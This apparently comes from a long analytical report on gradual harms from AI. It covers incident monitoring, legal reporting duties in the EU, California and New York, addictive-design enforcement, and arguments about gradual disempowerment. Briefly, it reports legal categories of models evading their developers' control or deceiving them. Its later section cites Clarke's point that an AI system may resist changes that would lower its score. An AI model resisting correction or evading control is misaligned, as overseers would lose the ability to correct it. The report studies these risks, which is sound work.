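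*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much can be learned from an incident database alone. It used statistical rules to sort each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion," much as health agencies describe an epidemic. It applied these rules separately to news reports about self-driving cars and to the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them.

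The two sources agreed on the phase in 15.3 percent of months. Chance alone would produce 9.7 percent. A standard measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, compares the improvement over chance with the largest possible improvement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the news database, which had no incidents in 54 percent of months. The official records never fell into the "no incidents" phase, so the two sources could not agree in those months. In the other months, they agreed about a third of the time, which is better but still too low to rely on the database to track risk. Journalists also have little reason to report minor collisions, which companies must report to the state.

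California's records also include miles driven, which are needed to calculate the rate of incidents per mile. The number of news incidents stayed about level while the cars drove more, which suggests that the rate fell, although the downward trend was not statistically significant.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* tries to estimate the denominator of an incident rate when nobody reports it. Its chatbot case study estimates that American users had about 4 million conversations seeking support about self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot responded badly in an estimated 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the rate of bad responses fell from 60 percent to 33 percent while the total harm grew.

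The direction of the estimated trend is more believable than the numbers. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and the figures on bad responses came from especially challenging conversations, so the true rates of bad responses were probably lower. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, their model assigned a 59 percent weight to use growing while harm per use fell, 10 percent to harm per use rising, and the rest to no clear conclusion.

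Counting incidents would have been much worse. One database had two matching cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Most of the increase came from two entries that each described large numbers of people or chatbots. The framework's developers also note that news-based databases favor dramatic events over chronic and diffuse ones. Even with a perfect denominator, these databases would miss harms that nobody recognizes well enough to report.

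### Pooling evidence: the case of rofecoxib

Pooling small studies can reveal a harm that each one missed. One example is the heart attack risk from rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. Heart attacks are common enough in older patients that a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller.

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 people a drug and 1,000 a placebo, and the drug doubles the expected number of heart attacks from 3 to 6. The expected difference is 3, and its standard error is √(6 + 3), also 3, so chance could easily explain a difference of that size. Across *n* such trials combined, the expected difference is 3*n* and its standard error is 3√*n*, so the difference is √*n* standard errors. Four trials bring it to 2 standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for significance, and nine bring it to 3.

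In 2000, a trial of about 8,000 patients found heart attacks in 0.4 percent of those taking the painkiller rofecoxib and 0.1 percent of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made rofecoxib, argued that naproxen protected the heart. It withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after another trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events in patients taking the drug as in those taking a placebo.

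Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined the earlier trials one by one in the order their results had become available. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among about 20,700 patients, and the pooled risk was 2.3 times as high with rofecoxib (95 percent confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). The evidence had therefore reached the usual standard for statistical significance almost four years before the drug was withdrawn.

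A large share of those heart attacks occurred in the naproxen trial, which used a high dose of rofecoxib, so the pooled result was less certain in 2000 than it looks now. Jüni's team found no clear sign that the risk depended on the comparison drug, but with so few heart attacks they could have missed such a link. Still, the result was strong enough to justify a placebo-controlled safety trial much earlier.

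A company could pool its A/B tests in the same way if every test recorded the same few possible harms, such as late-night use or users' reported sleep. This takes far more users than a holdout, but it requires no long wait, and the company is already running the tests. The company must include tests of the changes it rejected or correct for leaving them out. If it launches only the changes that look harmless, some will have looked harmless by luck, and the total measured harm of the launched changes will understate the damage.

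### False alarms and who should hold the data

Someone who repeatedly tests accumulating data will eventually find a "significant" result by chance. If each check has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent after five checks and 19 percent after ten. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check, which delays the detection of real harm.

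Checking many outcomes causes the same problem. A holdout study that compares 100 outcomes will produce about five false alarms on average, even if the product does nothing. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a few outcomes in advance, or by splitting the holdout in two and acting only when both halves show harm. If each half has a 2.5 percent chance of falsely showing harm, both will do so only about 0.06 percent of the time. But a real harm with an 80 percent chance of appearing in each half has only a 64 percent chance of appearing in both.

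How much evidence an alarm should require depends on what it leads to. If it leads to a survey of a few thousand users, a false alarm wastes little effort, and missing a real harm is much worse. An alarm that leads to withdrawing a useful product should require stronger evidence.

Companies are in the best position to run these studies because they have the logs and can assign users at random. But they also have reasons not to look for harm, or not to publish what they find. Five of the seven researchers on Facebook's ad study worked for Meta at the time. Pandora let its researchers publish their findings on condition that they didn't discuss what the company should do about them. These arrangements don't make the results wrong, but outsiders see only the studies that companies permit.

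No single organization has all the data needed to detect cumulative effects. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, point out that cloud providers know which businesses use a model, app makers know how people use it, and the people affected know what happened to them. They note that Britain's statistics office already receives anonymized payment data from card companies, which suggests similar sharing is possible for AI. But they warn that government scanning of private chats would threaten political freedom.

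A reasonable compromise would be for the company to run the holdout while an independent research body keeps the list of who is in it and surveys them. The company wouldn't see individual answers, and the research body could do its work without reading anyone's conversations. Both would agree on the outcomes before the study began, and the research body would publish the results whatever they were. This wouldn't work for crowding, where the danger comes from the combined positions of competing funds. Only a regulator could collect those positions without revealing each fund's trades to its rivals.

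The table shows how well each method suits the four kinds of system.

| Method | Feeds | Prices | Crowding | Assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run holdout | Good for direct effects on users, but misses changes in what everyone posts | Needs whole towns, because nearby sellers react | Impractical, because one fund's sales affect all the others | Good, if researchers also survey the holdout |
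| Surrogates | Useful if some holdouts confirm them | Weak, because margins can take a year to rise | Unusual shared movements in stock prices can warn of bad years, but not bad weeks | Risky, because users may rate harmful answers highly |
| Panels | Sleep, mood and attitudes | The same products and towns over several years | The same funds' positions and borrowing | Skills without help, relationships and well-being |
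| Trends in logs | What the feed shows and how long people watch | Prices and reactions to rivals' price changes | Trading records from many funds | Kinds of advice, if the classifier stays the same |
| Incident reports with a denominator | Weak, because few users notice gradual change | Weak, because buyers rarely notice a few cents | Too late, because the incident is the crash | Useful for severe cases |
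| Pooling | The same harm measures in every A/B test | Estimates from many towns | The sum of all funds' positions | Results from many trials of skill and well-being |

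## Which legal duties reach cumulative harm

Few companies will survey their users' sleep or keep a holdout group for ten years unless the law makes them. Some laws on AI and online platforms require companies to report specific harmful events, and others require them to keep checking how their products perform or affect people. Reporting laws almost always miss slow-onset harm, while laws that require regular checks can reach it if the company measures the right things.

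### Reporting under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
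- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link to its system, or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, 10 days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a breach that affects people in several countries.

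Suppose a company sells a learning assistant that grades pupils' answers and uses the grades to choose their next lesson. This use is on the Act's high-risk list. One million pupils use the assistant, and 50,000 of them would develop serious depression each year anyway. Each monthly update makes the assistant slightly harder to put down at night, which adds 250 cases a year. After two years, the 24 updates have raised the number of cases from 50,000 to 56,000 a year.

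The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests that such cases are serious enough to report. It counts a psychological disease as serious harm if it prevents someone from functioning day to day, and covers harm caused indirectly. But linking any particular case to the assistant is difficult, because only 6,000 of the 56,000 cases are due to it. The chance that it caused a given pupil's depression is therefore about 11 percent.

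If "reasonable likelihood" means more likely than not, no individual case would qualify until the extra cases outnumbered the original 50,000. At 250 extra cases per update, that would take 200 updates, or almost 17 years. A regulator might accept a lower probability, but it would then receive reports about many pupils whose depression had nothing to do with the assistant.

The provider could report the pattern instead. If it has a study showing 6,000 extra cases, it knows the assistant has seriously harmed people, even if it can't name them. The draft also aims to follow the OECD, whose definition of an AI incident includes a "series of events."

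But a report requires an incident or malfunction. The draft describes a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to match the performance in the provider's technical documentation. This could provide a fixed baseline for accuracy. If the documentation promises that 95 percent of grades will be correct and accuracy slips to 85 percent over three years, the provider can't excuse the decline by comparing each month with the last. But the learning assistant could grade perfectly and hold pupils' attention exactly as its designers wanted, which would not count as a malfunction.

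Under the draft, a widespread breach must qualify as a serious incident before the two-day deadline applies, so a mild effect may never trigger that deadline, even if it reaches millions of people.

The Act's requirements for the listed high-risk uses, including education, start in December 2027, so the reporting duty will have little effect on them before then. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs," although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore argue that an older product remains exempt because none of its small updates was significant. Regulators could counter this argument by comparing the current design with the one from December 2027.

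### Critical incidents in California and New York

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. They must report a "critical safety incident," which includes harm from a "catastrophic risk." The harm must reach the thresholds mentioned earlier (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage) in "a single incident," and the model must have done one of three things:

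- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The other critical incidents involve stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), loss of control, and a model that deceives its developer. The first two count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

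If the learning assistant runs on such a model, its 6,000 extra cases of depression a year far exceed the limit of 50, but they don't come from a single incident. Even if they did, the model would have done none of the three things on the list. California also requires an annual review of some of the law's definitions, but only those that determine which models and developers the law applies to.

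The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same gap. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has a much shorter deadline than California's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

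| Law | Reporting deadline | Would the learning assistant's harm become reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other incidents | Perhaps, if a study finds the total and the provider treats the design as a malfunction |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | No |

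A developer can comply fully with both American laws and never have to find out whether its product gradually makes people ill. It would be unfair to call this a drafting error, since lawmakers wanted early warning of disasters.

### Duties to look for a trend

Article 72 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. Providers must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance throughout a system's lifetime and, where relevant, study how the system interacts with other AI systems.

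This duty doesn't depend on an incident, so it applies to the learning assistant from its first day. But its purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's technical requirements, and a provider might track grading accuracy for years without asking how well pupils sleep. Those requirements include managing foreseeable risks to health, so a regulator could reasonably require the provider to ask about sleep. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by September 2027. It could use the template to ask providers to name the harms they are tracking and compare current levels with those on a fixed date.

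The Act refers to slow harm most directly in its ban on manipulative AI, which has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes "harms that may be accumulated over time" and states that the company need not intend them. But the ban requires manipulation, deception or the exploitation of vulnerable people, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. The recital also protects ordinary advertising and other legitimate commercial practices. A feed that only gets better at showing people videos they like could easily fall outside the ban.

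The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to feeds. It places special duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess, at least once a year, "systemic risks" from the design and functioning of their services, including their algorithms. These risks include serious negative consequences for people's "physical and mental well-being." The companies must reduce the risks they find, pay for an annual independent audit, and give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks.

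Each weekly update to the imaginary feed lengthens sessions, which began at one hour, by 0.4 percent. The DSA requires a separate assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on these risks, and no single update would qualify. But the annual assessment covers the whole service, so it should include the year's increase from 60 to 74 minutes. Platforms must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years. An auditor who compared documents from the start and end of that period could see that sessions had grown to about 112 minutes.

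The DSA's weak point is that each company assesses itself and chooses most of the measures. Researchers can request data that a platform holds, but the law doesn't entitle them to make it run a holdout experiment or survey its users. If the company hasn't studied its users' sleep, there may be no useful data on it to request.

### Enforcement against addictive design

The European Commission has begun to use the DSA against designs that keep people scrolling. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission objected to infinite scrolling because it keeps rewarding users with new content and could put them in "autopilot mode." The Commission also criticized TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night.

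TikTok called the findings "categorically false." The maximum fine is 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025, which would make the maximum about $11 billion.

In July 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook over concerns about addictive use, particularly among children and vulnerable adults (Law360, *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*). The features at issue were infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission*, 2026). In November the EU told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026).

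In these cases, the Commission can object to a foreseeable risk, and to a company's failure to assess or reduce it, without identifying an injured user or a harmful update. That suits slow-onset harm well. But the Commission's findings don't settle the scientific questions. For example, the YouTube studies described earlier found little support for a rabbit hole effect. A rule against one design feature may also have little effect if people keep scrolling for other reasons.

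U.S. juries have considered similar harms. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. It awarded her $6 million in total. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. That test allows for other causes and doesn't require a single harmful event.

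That same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, in a case about children's safety on its platforms. Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, disputed the verdicts against them.

The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can hold companies responsible for harm that built up over years. But lawsuits work best for people with severe, well-documented injuries and a long record of heavy use. A depressed pupil who can show only an 11 percent chance that the learning assistant caused the depression would have a much weaker case, and someone who lost a few minutes of sleep a night would have no reason to sue.

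### Harm from many low-risk systems

A regulator could check every product separately and still miss harm from using them together. Šucha (2026) argues in *The silent accumulation* that AI systems individually too low-risk for strict regulation may together weaken people's attention, emotional control, relationships, independent judgment and sense of identity. He compares them to pollutants that are each below the legal limit but dangerous in combination.

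Šucha distinguishes three ways effects could combine. Suppose each of five apps, used alone, lowers people's scores on an attention test by one point. If the effects are additive, using all five lowers scores by five points. If they are synergistic, meaning they amplify one another, the drop might be eight. In the third case there is a threshold, so four apps together have no effect and adding a fifth causes a sudden drop. A regulator who tested one app at a time would never find the synergy or the threshold.

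The evidence for harm in combination is weak. Šucha reports that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, but the average effect is small. Studies of whether a phone's mere presence impairs thinking have had mixed results. Large studies found only small associations between digital technology use and teenagers' well-being. Šucha considers the evidence on delegated decisions strongest, including a link between GPS use and poorer spatial memory. Much of this research is correlational, and much of it concerns phones and other technology that needn't involve AI.

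Šucha's theory predicts small individual effects, so finding them doesn't refute it. But researchers would also find them if the products did little harm even together. He labels the cumulative effects speculative and lists results that would count against each one.

A direct test of whether two apps interact would randomly assign people to use neither, one, or both. If each app alone lowers scores by one point and using both lowers them by three, the extra point is the interaction. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as detecting a single app's effect of the same size, which may partly explain why evidence of interactions is scarce.

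Šucha proposes that developers assess how their products add to people's existing exposure, and that governments add tests of attention and emotional control to surveys they already run. The surveys seem the better place to start, because no developer knows which other apps its users have. He also suggests simulating populations over a decade to avoid waiting for results. Simulations could help compare policies, but they can't establish that the harm exists, because the modeler chooses its size. His plan begins with several years of measurement and accepts that the case for intensive regulation weakens if no association appears.

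### How chemical regulation came to cover long-term exposure

American regulators faced a similar problem with chemicals and radiation. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* says that until the late 1960s, regulators focused mostly on acute poisoning, which appears within days or weeks. Then laboratories learned to detect substances at a few parts per billion, and researchers found signs that low doses could cause cancer or harm reproduction.

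The Delaney Clause of 1958 banned any food additive that caused cancer in humans or animals, whatever the dose. When the Food and Drug Administration used it against artificial sweeteners, critics objected that the test rats had been fed unrealistically large amounts. Meanwhile, federal agencies produced very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses.

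Suppose a dose of 100 units gives cancer to 10 percent of rats, and people receive 1 unit. If the risk is proportional to the dose, 0.1 percent of people will get cancer, or 1,000 in every million. If doses below 5 units are harmless, nobody will. An experiment on a few hundred rats can't distinguish these possibilities, so regulators have to choose an assumption.

The National Research Council's 1983 report, known as the Red Book, made such choices easier to see. It separated risk assessment from the political decision about how much risk to accept, and divided the assessment into four stages: identifying a hazard, estimating how harm varies with dose, measuring exposure, and describing the overall risk. For a feed, researchers would estimate how much sleep people lose at different levels of use, and a regulator would then decide how much loss justifies a rule.

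The separation doesn't always hold. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk. According to the same essay, the order cited no supporting evidence and was part of a plan to expand nuclear power.

The comparison between chemicals and AI has limits. According to the essay, a chemical stays the same, while a small adjustment can change how safe a model is, so a ten-year study may describe a product that no longer exists. Restricting a feed or chatbot can also restrict speech. Šucha adds that people use technology consciously, whereas nobody chooses to drink lead. Some chemicals also stay in the body for years, while a user's sleep may recover soon after she deletes an app.

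AI is in one respect easier to study than suspected poisons. Researchers can't ethically give thousands of people a suspected poison, but companies routinely assign users different versions of a feed at random. Regulators therefore don't need to rely on animal studies to estimate the effect of a small exposure to AI.

### The case against wider duties

Long-term monitoring has large fixed costs. If a holdout and an annual survey cost €500,000, a platform with 45 million users pays about one cent per user, while a startup with 10,000 users pays €50. Limiting the duty to large companies, as the DSA does, spares startups this expense but exempts the many small products that worry Šucha. Public surveys could cover those products without requiring every startup to run its own study.

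A stronger objection is that much of the suspected harm is unproven. Requiring companies to redesign products because of weak correlations could deprive people of things they value without improving their health. But a duty to investigate needs less evidence than a duty to redesign. If regulators wait for proof before requiring measurement, they may wait indefinitely, because companies often control the data and experiments. DuPont's toxicologists linked low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals," to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and the company suppressed the evidence.

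Current reporting rules can discourage companies from investigating. The AI Act's deadlines begin when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that runs a careful study takes on obligations that a competitor that doesn't investigate avoids. The study's findings may also help people sue the company. Requiring every large company to run the same study would remove much of the advantage of not investigating.

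Monitoring also threatens privacy, because tracking a person's decline means linking information about her over months or years. If an independent body surveyed the people in a holdout, as suggested earlier, regulators would not receive anyone's conversations.

Finally, regulators could receive too many reports to use. The Commission's draft guidance limits reporting to serious incidents partly to avoid a flood of information that requires no action. At the rate found in the study of Claude conversations, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have to report about 28 million severe reality-distortion cases a year. An annual report of the rate, calculated the same way each time, would be shorter and more useful.

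Even good measurements can become an excuse for delay. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that risk assessment for chemicals had become "massive overcomplication" that could postpone action on harms people already experienced. One safeguard is to decide in advance what result would require action. A regulator might require a platform to investigate and respond if late-night sessions become 10 percent longer than they were on a fixed date. The imaginary feed would reach that limit after 24 weeks.

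## Whether gradual harms could add up to a catastrophe

Several researchers argue that gradual harms from AI could add up to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Harms such as lost sleep, higher gasoline prices and weaker skills are far less severe than that. Earlier writing about such a catastrophe from AI mostly concerned sudden events, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control.

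### Four accounts

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a world in which people slowly lose the ability to steer society. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) breaks the argument into steps. Machine learning is better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, so people give AI systems measurable proxies for what they want and use the systems in policing, lawmaking and business. The systems do well and gain influence. Eventually the proxies diverge from what people want, but by then people can't take the influence back. For example, an AI police service that minimizes complaints might offer better protection to people who don't file any.

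Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many different AI systems cause small disruptions that spread through connected parts of the economy, politics and the military. The disruptions amplify one another, and society gets worse at correcting itself, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse.

She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Misinformation has ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

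In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose influence without any crash, even if they keep the right to vote. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need shrinks as AI takes over human labor and thinking. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to worsen the others, since economic power shapes both culture and politics. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a largely sympathetic response, highlights their point that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, a constraint that disappears once AI makes human labor obsolete.

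Christiano's scenario assumes that developers haven't learned to give AI systems the goals people want. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly as instructed.

The "trajectory neglect" thesis of Li and colleagues is more modest. They argue that people underestimate harms that depend on a long history of use because they focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. Such harms have no striking moment. They are hard to attribute, because users bring their own problems to an assistant, and hard to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a period and a baseline. Li and colleagues don't claim that these harms are as severe as existential threats. Their thesis could be true even if gradual harms never cause a catastrophe, so it is a reason to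 investigate them but not to expect disaster.

### The argument in premises

The three accounts of catastrophe share an argument:

1. Optimization erodes valuable things that nobody measures.
2. The damage persists, or different kinds of damage make one another worse.
3. People become less able to correct the damage as it grows.
4. So the damage could become irreversible before people stop it.

The argument depends on the claim about correction because damage levels off if people repair a fixed share of it each year. In a simple model with 4 units of new damage a year and a fifth of the total repaired annually, damage settles at 20 units, even after a severe shock.

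Now suppose the capacity for repair shrinks as damage grows and disappears at 100 units. With *D* units of damage, people repair

0.2 × *D* × (1 − *D*/100)

units a year. This never exceeds 5. If new damage exceeds 5 units a year, the total grows until people can't repair anything. If new damage is lower, the total settles, but a large enough shock can push it past the point of recovery.

| New damage per year | Level where damage settles | Shock that prevents recovery |
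|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 45 |
| 4.5 | 34 | 32 |
| 4.9 | 43 | 14 |
| 5.1 | Never settles | None needed |

As new damage rises from 4 to 4.9 units a year, total damage rises by about half, which might not look alarming. But the largest shock society can survive shrinks by more than two-thirds. This example illustrates Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, but its numbers are invented, so it is not evidence that the real capacity for repair behaves this way.

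### Institutions that survive bad proxies

The theorems described earlier about incomplete proxies support the claim that optimization erodes unmeasured things, at least in the long run. The obvious objection is that people have pursued bad proxies for centuries without losing control of their societies. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether Christiano's scenario is likely enough to worry about, partly because of historical precedent, though it treats none of its objections as decisive.

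American police departments track crime with a system called CompStat, and its figures affect officers' pay and promotions. One year, reported crime in New York was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 percent. If police had recorded every crime at the start, they were now missing two out of three. Clarke thinks the pressure to improve these figures may have left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat. Clarke also sees some harm in the pressure on academics to publish, but universities still produce important research, and it isn't obvious that a better system exists.

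In both cases the proxy lost much of its meaning, but the institution kept operating. Clarke replies that AI systems may lack the common sense and checks and balances that limit the damage in human institutions. Officers who manipulated crime figures were also easier to catch than a machine learning system might be.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah disputed this last point in a comment on Clarke's essay. He argued that machine learning systems are easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing employees one at a time needn't make an institution harder to understand, though replacing the whole institution with a single system might. Clarke agreed that Christiano's scenario is closer to replacing employees. Shah also pointed out that an algorithm with a bad proxy can still be better than the people it replaces.

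There is good evidence that optimization often damages something. To cause a catastrophe, it would have to damage things that society depends on, and do so faster than people can improve the proxies. Researchers could test for this by comparing a proxy with an independent measure, such as reported crime with surveys asking people whether they have been victims. A gap that widened every year after an AI system took over the task would support the premise, while a gap that stayed small, or closed once people noticed it, would count against it.

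### Harms that may have nothing to do with each other

Most of the evidence that damage persists covers weeks or months. The political shift among X users may have outlasted the algorithm that caused it, but changes in mood faded within days. Li and colleagues cite a study in which three weeks with a sycophantic assistant affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with human company. Nobody knows whether such effects last for years.

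Finance provides the best evidence of interaction. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* treats financial crises as the model case for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. The system looked sound as long as a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Once reserves were low enough, trouble could spread from bank to bank, although no single bank had caused the weakness.

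But banks lend to each other and own similar assets, while no comparable link connects a feed that keeps people awake with software that raises the price of gasoline. Some harms could also limit others. People who no longer trust what they see online may be harder to manipulate, and workers who lose their jobs to automation may vote to regulate it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. This is a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram allows for temporary recoveries. But in her story she does choose the links that lead to disaster, and she acknowledges uncertainty about how different feedback loops interact.

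If the harms do interact, a shock in one area should do more damage in others than it used to. A power cut in 2036 might cause larger market losses and more unrest than a similar one in 2026. If the effects stayed about the same while AI use grew, the claim that the harms interact would look weaker. This evidence will always be thin, because large shocks are rare, no two are alike, and researchers have no control group.

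### Will people correct the damage?

Clarke gives five reasons why people might fail to take influence back from AI systems:

- **Competition.** A police chief who gives up a predictive algorithm may miss crime targets that other departments meet.
- **Lobbying.** Companies that profit from a system will resist rules against it. Facebook spent $17 million on lobbying the US government in 2019.
- **Ambiguity.** Whatever the systems optimize will look excellent, so critics will have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
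- **Dependence.** If AI replaces most doctors, medical schools may close, and nobody will be left to take over.
- **Opposition.** An AI system may resist changes that would lower its score.

Clarke expects that competition, lobbying and ambiguity would mainly cause delay, but that dependence and opposition could make the loss permanent. Shah agrees that dependence and opposition matter most.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonization of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools. Each tribe had good reason to trade, because rivals with guns devastated those without them. But the sales brought more settlers. In 1848 the British bought over 30 percent of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money, and they later turned to confiscation and war. The case shows how sensible individual choices can lead a people to lose control of their future.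 The settlers were a rival group with their own interests and an army, so the parallel fits best if AI systems come to act like such a group, and it fits feeds or pricing software less well.

The strongest reason for optimism is that people notice and fight back. Jedlička points to the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He adds that the skilled professionals AI now threatens may be better at organizing than earlier workers. The United States, China and the European Union also have very different institutions, so a worldwide loss of influence would require all of them to fail. The recent European cases against addictive design fit his view.

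Jedlička concedes that resistance can fail. Suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order, and humanity's escape from earlier traps may reflect survivorship bias. Kulveit's argument suggests that resistance could also lose force if AI replaced workers. The writers could strike because studios needed scripts from them. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would put no pressure on the studios. Past resistance is therefore least reassuring in the situation that worries Kulveit most, although people could still vote and boycott products.

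Warnings may also come too late. A serious early accident might persuade the public to support strict rules on AI. Vredenburgh doubts that this would work for gradual risks, because a weakening system can absorb every shock until it reaches a tipping point. Clarke notes that people are more likely to notice rapid damage but have less time to repair it.

Even cautious regulators could miss the danger if they judge each decision separately. Suppose a regulator blocks any system with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a thousand AI systems each add an independent risk of 0.01 percent. Every system passes, but the combined risk is about 9.5 percent. Vredenburgh concludes that the precautionary principle, which advises against policies with a sufficient chance of very serious harm, can't be used to decide what to do until someone chooses how many decisions to judge together.

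Central banks use stress tests to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop ways of measuring how vulnerable other social systems are to AI. A hospital could, for example, practice working without AI for one day a year. If it managed 90 percent of its usual work in 2027 but only 50 percent in 2032, its dependence would have grown. Regulators could also test the premise that correction weakens by recording how long it takes to fix each harm after the first good evidence of it. If the premise is right, these delays should get longer over time. A drill at one hospital can't show how a whole country would cope, though, because a struggling hospital can send patients to another one.

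### How permanent, and how bad?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Depending on AI or losing control for a while isn't enough. For example, a government that lets AI run its tax office has only delegated a task if it could still replace the system.

Even permanent change need not be catastrophic. Clarke cites the spread of farming, which hardly anyone would call an existential catastrophe, though it arguably made life worse on average for thousands of years. Farming communities couldn't easily go back, because their populations had grown too large to live by hunting and gathering and they had lost the skills to do so.

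Clarke leaves open how bad Christiano's world would be. Humans might slowly die out, or spend their lives in addictive virtual realities. Or they might live well with help from AI but have less say over the distant future. Clarke thinks Christiano had in mind a future in which human values still have some influence but are only one force among many. That would be a large loss compared with what humanity might have achieved, but most people might be better off than they are now.

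Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread worldwide, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to show that such a crisis would be irreversible.

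Current evidence can't establish that a loss of human influence would be permanent. One reversal could disprove a claim that a particular loss is permanent, but no observation, however long, could prove that people will never regain their influence.

### A thesis that is hard to refute

Almost any course of events can seem to fit the argument. If nothing goes wrong for 20 years, society may not have reached the tipping point yet. If people get richer, the systems may be optimizing wealth at the expense of something else. If people protest, the protests may be too weak. In a comment on Kulveit's *Gradual disempowerment*, a reader made the milder complaint that the paper needed more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

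Kasirzadeh answers the related objection that her model is too complex to be useful by arguing that its complexity is an advantage, because it leads researchers to look for critical thresholds, compounding effects and early warning signs. This is only partly convincing, because monitoring can test the hypothesis only if researchers say in advance which results would make them less worried. They could do that for a proxy's accuracy, the spread of shocks or the speed of repairs, but not for a claim that some unspecified tipping point lies ahead.

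### Should sudden risks come first?

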